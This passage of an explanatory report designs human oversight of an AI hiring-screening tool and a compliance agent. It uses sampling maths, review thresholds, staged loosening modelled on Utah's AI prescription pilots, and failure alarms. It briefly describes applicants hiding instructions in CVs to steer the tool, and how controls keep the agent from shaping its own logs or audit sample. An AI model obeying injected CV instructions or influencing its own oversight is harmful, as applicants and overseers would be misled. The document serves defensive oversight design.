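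Checking a sample of results lets the employer estimate how many faults the agent misses. In a month of 20 working days, reviewers would check 4,000 results and, if they overlooked nothing, find about eight faults. That is consistent with anywhere from 20 to 76 misses a day. The employer could tell that the agent misses dozens of faults a day rather than hundreds, but could not reliably detect a rise from 40 to 60.

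The employer can learn more from the same 200 checks by using half of them to examine a suspected problem. Suppose 30 of the 40 missed faults are among the 2,000 unflagged applicants with career breaks. A hundred checks in that group would include 1.5 faults a day on average. The other hundred should stay random, because only random checks can reveal a kind of fault that nobody expected.

A fault in the sample is most useful for finding similar faults elsewhere. If a reviewer discovers that the tool rejected a nurse because it did not recognise her Portuguese licence, software can search for every other applicant with that licence. The employer can then correct many more cases than the sample contains, provided the rejections have not gone out. Most rejections are not urgent, so the employer could hold them for a week and have reviewers sample them while they can still be changed.

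### When to hold an action

Holding a result for a reviewer is worthwhile when

p × H × c > R + D,

where p is the probability that the result is faulty, H is the harm a faulty result would do, c is the share of such faults that reviewers catch, R is the cost of the review and D is the cost of the delay. The left side is the harm that a review prevents on average.

Suppose a wrongly rejected applicant had one chance in 20 of getting a job worth €10,000 to her, so H is €500. Each review costs €5, made up of €4 for six minutes of the reviewer's time and €1 for the delay. Reviewing a flagged result prevents harm worth 160 ÷ 600 × €500 × 0.7, or about €93. Reviewing an unflagged result prevents harm worth 40 ÷ 19,400 × €500 × 0.7, or about €0.72. The employer should therefore hold the flagged results for review and release the others.

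This conclusion depends on numbers the employer knows poorly. If a wrong rejection did €5,000 of harm, reviewing an unflagged result would prevent about €7.20 of harm on average, and the employer would have to hire 400 reviewers. But if those reviewers caught only 40% of the faults among so many sound results, each review would prevent only about €4.10 of harm, less than the review would cost. Since applicants bear most of the harm, someone outside the hiring department should set the harm figure, H.

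If reviewers never caught a certain kind of fault, the catch rate and therefore the left side would be zero, and the employer would release every result with that fault, however harmful. That is sensible for trivial faults, but for serious ones the employer should improve the review or stop using the tool for that decision.

This arithmetic cannot override an applicant's rights. No amount of saved time justifies rejecting an applicant because she is pregnant, so if the agent finds evidence that the tool considered pregnancy, the employer must hold the result. The employer must also involve a person wherever the law requires it, however much time automation would save.

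Irreversible actions also need a limit, because harm is hardest to estimate when nobody can undo it. The AEPD includes sending communications among its examples of irreversible actions that need human approval. Taken literally, this would cover every rejection email. The employer can keep most wrong rejections reversible by letting applicants ask for reconsideration within 14 days of the email and holding a few interview places open until then.

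### Who does each step

| Step | Who does it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Logging each result | Software that the compliance agent cannot alter | The agent should not control the evidence about its own work. |
| Flagging | The compliance agent | People cannot check 20,000 results a day. |
| Rejecting a flagged applicant | A reviewer | The decision may need facts that are not in the file. |
| Suspending the tool | The agent can pause it, but only an overseer can restart it | A needless pause does less harm than a late one. |
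| Reporting an incident | The agent drafts the report, and an overseer decides and sends it | Somebody has to make a legal judgement and answer for it. |
| Changing a threshold | An overseer | The threshold determines which applicants a person sees. |

A separate program should draw the random sample of unflagged results, so that the agent cannot influence which of its own decisions people check.

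A reviewer who decides on flagged applicants needs the same authority, time and access to outside facts as a bank employee who decides on accounts. The AEPD also asks for suitable training and independence from pressure.

The unflagged rejections go out without human involvement, so the employer needs one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR. If none applies, the design with 12 reviewers is unlawful for those rejections, however good the agent is. If one does apply, applicants can generally still ask for a person to reconsider. If there were 17,000 unflagged rejections a day and 1% of those applicants objected, reviewing the 170 objections at 20 minutes each would take 57 hours, nearly as long as the flagged cases.

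The agent can pause the tool on its own because waiting for a person may harm applicants. If the tool suddenly rejects everyone over 50, a ten-minute delay could affect hundreds of people. The AEPD recommends "circuit breakers" that stop an agent automatically when they detect a predefined anomaly. The pause should cover only the affected type of job, or someone could stop all hiring by submitting a batch of strange applications. Restarting should wait until the overseer finds out what went wrong, because it exposes applicants to the tool again.

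For an incident report, the agent can assemble the times, the tool's version and a list of affected applicants within minutes. Judging whether the facts amount to a serious incident is harder. The AI Act requires the employer to report serious incidents to the tool's provider immediately, so the overseer should not wait for a perfect draft.

The threshold for flagging determines how many people get a human check. Suppose the overseer raised it so that the agent flagged only 200 results a day, 100 of them faulty. Four reviewers could handle the queue, and they would correct 70 faults instead of 112. Neither the reviewers, who would have less work, nor the manager who pays them should make that choice alone. The agent may lower the threshold temporarily when it detects something unusual, but it should never raise it.

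### Holding only what depends on the disputed step

Putting one hiring decision on hold need not stop the rest of the process. Suppose the agent flags the rejection of Maria, an applicant for a job with eight interview places. Seven places go to applicants who scored far higher than she did, and the eighth would go to someone who scored only slightly higher. The employer can send the first seven invitations immediately, since Maria's case cannot affect them. Her rejection, the eighth invitation and the closing of the vacancy have to wait until her case is resolved.

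One fault can also affect many results. If Maria's case shows that the tool deducts points for career breaks, the result of every applicant with a career break is in doubt. Checking 2,000 of these results by hand would take 200 hours. The employer can instead hold those rejections while engineers correct the tool, then use it to rescore the applicants.

*Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (Kang, 2026) uses dependencies to decide how closely people should oversee AI-written code, which could include an update to the screening tool. For a strategic function such as loan approval, a person approves the plan before the agent writes any code and later approves the release. For other code that affects customers, a person approves only the release, and most internal code goes live automatically. A change that looks internal still gets the strictest oversight if it is one dependency away from a strategic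 function. Kang estimates that this approach preserves 84–97% of the speed of unsupervised coding, based on assumed figures, not measurements.

Kang also wants uncertain cases to get the strictest oversight, but the published procedure does not always ensure this. The question of whether code affects customers comes before the question of how certain the classification is. As a result, an uncertain change to code that customers use directly gets the middle level of oversight, while an equally uncertain internal change gets the strictest. An employer that adopts the procedure should put the questions about certainty and dependencies before the one about customers.

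### The "rule of 2"

The AEPD's "rule of 2" bars an agent from combining uncontrolled input, sensitive information and automatic action without human supervision. It does not set how many people must check a decision. The rule began in 2021 as a security guideline for web browsers, and others later adapted it to AI agents.

The screening tool combines all three, and applicants can even hide instructions to it in their CVs. The compliance agent doesn't solve this, since it is not a person and reads the same CVs. The employer would have to give up one of the three:

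| What the employer gives up | What changes | Is it practical? |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic action | A person releases every result. | Only with far more staff or far fewer applications |
| Uncontrolled input | Applicants answer fixed questions instead of uploading a CV. | Yes, for jobs with clear requirements |
| Sensitive information | The tool works without personal data. | No, because an application consists of personal data |

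For jobs that need a CV, the employer could split the tool into two programs. The first would read the CV and enter facts such as years of experience into a form with fixed fields, but could not act on them. The second would act on the form without seeing the CV. An instruction hidden in the CV might still make the first program enter ten years of experience instead of two, but it could not make the second program reject a rival or send out other people's data. This reduces the risk without fully meeting the rule, because the content of the form still comes from the CV.

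The AEPD describes the rule as a minimum focused on cybersecurity, and a tool that satisfies it can still discriminate. Data protection law also requires, for instance, that decisions be based on accurate information and that the tool use no more information than necessary.

### Singapore's framework

Singapore's framework for agentic AI is broader than the rule of 2 but contains no comparable prohibition. The law firm CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* describes it as a best-practice guide that the government published on 22 January 2026. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a statement from the country's digital ministry, MDDI, says organisations should limit an agent's autonomy and access in advance, define significant checkpoints that require a person's approval, test the agent and restrict it to approved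 services, and inform and train its users.

The hiring workflow fits most of this. Splitting the tool limits its access, and holding flagged results creates a checkpoint. But the employer has to decide for itself what makes a checkpoint significant. A flagged rejection clearly qualifies and an interview reminder does not. For the 19,400 results in between, the employer still needs something like the holding rule. Training users does little for applicants, because the tool's users are the employer's recruiters.

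Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework* adds that the framework advises companies to account for automation bias in human review by combining approval checkpoints with regular audits and real-time monitoring. This is good advice for an employer whose reviewers pass 48 faulty results a day. The framework also recommends dividing responsibility clearly among teams and, through contracts, among companies. The employer's contract could require the provider to give notice before changing the model behind the tool, because the error rates the employer measured apply only to the version it tested.

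### Loosening oversight in stages

Before launch, the employer does not know that its agent will catch 160 of 200 faults. The US state of Utah faces a similar problem with AI systems that prescribe medicine, and it removes human checks in stages. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that the state has allowed a system from Nolla Health to write initial acne prescriptions, with three stages of physician review. An earlier pilot by Doctronic covers prescription renewals, on terms set out in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The last column of the table shows how the employer might adapt this staged approach.

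| Stage | Doctronic (renewals) | Nolla Health (acne) | The employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A physician reviews each renewal before it goes out, for the first 250 patients. | Two physicians approve each prescription, for the first 100 patients. | Reviewers check every result, at 500 applications a day. |
| 2 | Physicians review every decision afterwards, for the next 1,000 patients. | A physician reviews every case afterwards, for up to 500 patients. | At 2,000 applications a day, reviewers check flagged results and 400 others. |
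| 3 | Physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month. | A physician reviews 10% each month, and every escalation or side effect. | At 20,000 applications a day, reviewers check flagged results and 200 others. |

The details about Nolla come from ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) instead describes daily reviews in the second stage and a weekly sample in the third. ABC News reports that Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state to advance.

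The employer should not copy the 95% target. Its screening tool is right 99% of the time, so it would meet the target even if nobody corrected its 200 daily faults. The target is not very demanding for Nolla either, since the company says clinicians already agree with more than 96% of its system's recommendations. Even if none of 100 patients suffers a serious adverse event, the true rate could be as high as 3%.

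A better test for the employer is the share of faults the compliance agent catches. At 500 applications a day, ten reviewers would check 10,000 results in four weeks, and about 100 of those would be faulty. If the reviewers worked carefully enough to find nearly all of these, and the agent had flagged 80, its true catch rate would probably be between 71% and 87%. Kang's conditions for loosening oversight include 20 clean releases in a row, which would be much too weak here because a tool with faults in 1% of its results has an 82% chance of producing 20 clean ones.

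Utah originally let Doctronic leave the first stage after 250 prescriptions in total, but each group of medications now needs its own 250, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The employer should likewise assess nursing jobs separately from warehouse jobs. The office is also less willing to test a use when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. On that principle, the employer should start with jobs it advertises all year, where it can easily reconsider someone it wrongly rejected.

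Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that in April 2026 Utah's Medical Licensing Board strongly recommended suspending the renewals pilot. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) shows that the board was worried about the system authorising refills independently. The division defended the safeguards and promised to involve the board more. After about three months, a practitioner was still authorising every request and the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The pilot had therefore not yet tested the independent authorisation that worried the board.

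Utah must also approve a company's move to the next stage, and its agreements aim to ensure that a company gains nothing by escalating fewer cases. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which covers Nolla, allows changes to the safety protocol only in writing and signed by every party. The employer has no such outside check, and it saves on salaries whenever the agent flags fewer cases. It should therefore leave the decision to advance to an overseer whose budget does not depend on the number of reviewers. Tightening oversight needs no such procedure, and Kang would do it immediately after an anomaly or a security incident.

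### When the queue overflows

Suppose a popular advertisement doubles applications to 40,000 a day. The agent flags 1,200 results, 320 of them faulty, but the 12 reviewers have time for only 600.

The reviewers could spend three minutes on each case instead of six. If their catch rate fell to 40%, they would correct 128 faults and let 192 take effect. If they kept to six minutes and left half the cases waiting, they would correct 112 faults and let 48 take effect, while another 160 faulty results stayed on hold. Working faster would correct 16 more faults that day but let four times as many take effect.

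The software therefore has to hold flagged cases by default until a person reviews them. If it released any result that nobody had reviewed within 48 hours, flagged cases would escape review when reviewers were busiest.

With 12 reviewers, the backlog would grow by 600 cases a day and reach 3,000 after five days. It would then never shrink, because an ordinary day already fills their time. With 15 reviewers, it would reach 2,250 and take another 15 working days to clear. The employer therefore needs more reviewing capacity than the average caseload requires.

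While flagged cases are backed up, the overseer can extend application deadlines, slow the tool's intake or bring in other trained staff. Raising the threshold for flags would also shorten the queue, but only by letting more faults through unseen. Reviewers should start with the cases where a check prevents the most harm, rather than the oldest. If a case cannot wait because the job starts tomorrow, the employer can invite the applicant to interview, since an unnecessary interview usually does less harm than a wrong rejection. The employer should do this rarely, because applicants who knew about it might try to get flagged.

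### When the compliance agent fails

If the compliance agent stops working, new results should wait. The 12 reviewers can check only 600 of the 20,000 that arrive each day, so the overseer has to choose the most urgent jobs. The AEPD recommends a contingency plan that sets out what to do in such a failure, who does it and with what resources.

A failure that nobody notices is more dangerous. If a faulty update made the agent pass everything, the daily number of flags would fall from 600 to zero, and a simple alarm outside the agent could detect this. If the mix of applications is steady, chance rarely moves the count by more than about 50, so the alarm could go off at 450 with few false alarms.

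The count might hardly change if the agent stopped recognising only one kind of fault, such as a penalty for career breaks. To catch this, the employer can run 100 old results with known faults, including several of each kind, through the agent every morning before any new results go out. It can also use a fixed check that doesn't rely on the agent, such as software that runs an application through the tool twice, once as written and once with the career break filled in, and flags it if the result changes. Such a check is especially useful if the tool and the agent use the same language model, because they may then make the same mistakes.

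When the morning test fails, every result since the last successful test is in doubt, which could mean 20,000 applications. The overseer stops all releases until engineers have repaired the agent, which then rechecks those results. Some invitations will already have gone out, but if the employer waits a week before sending rejections, none of the wrongly rejected applicants will have received one yet.
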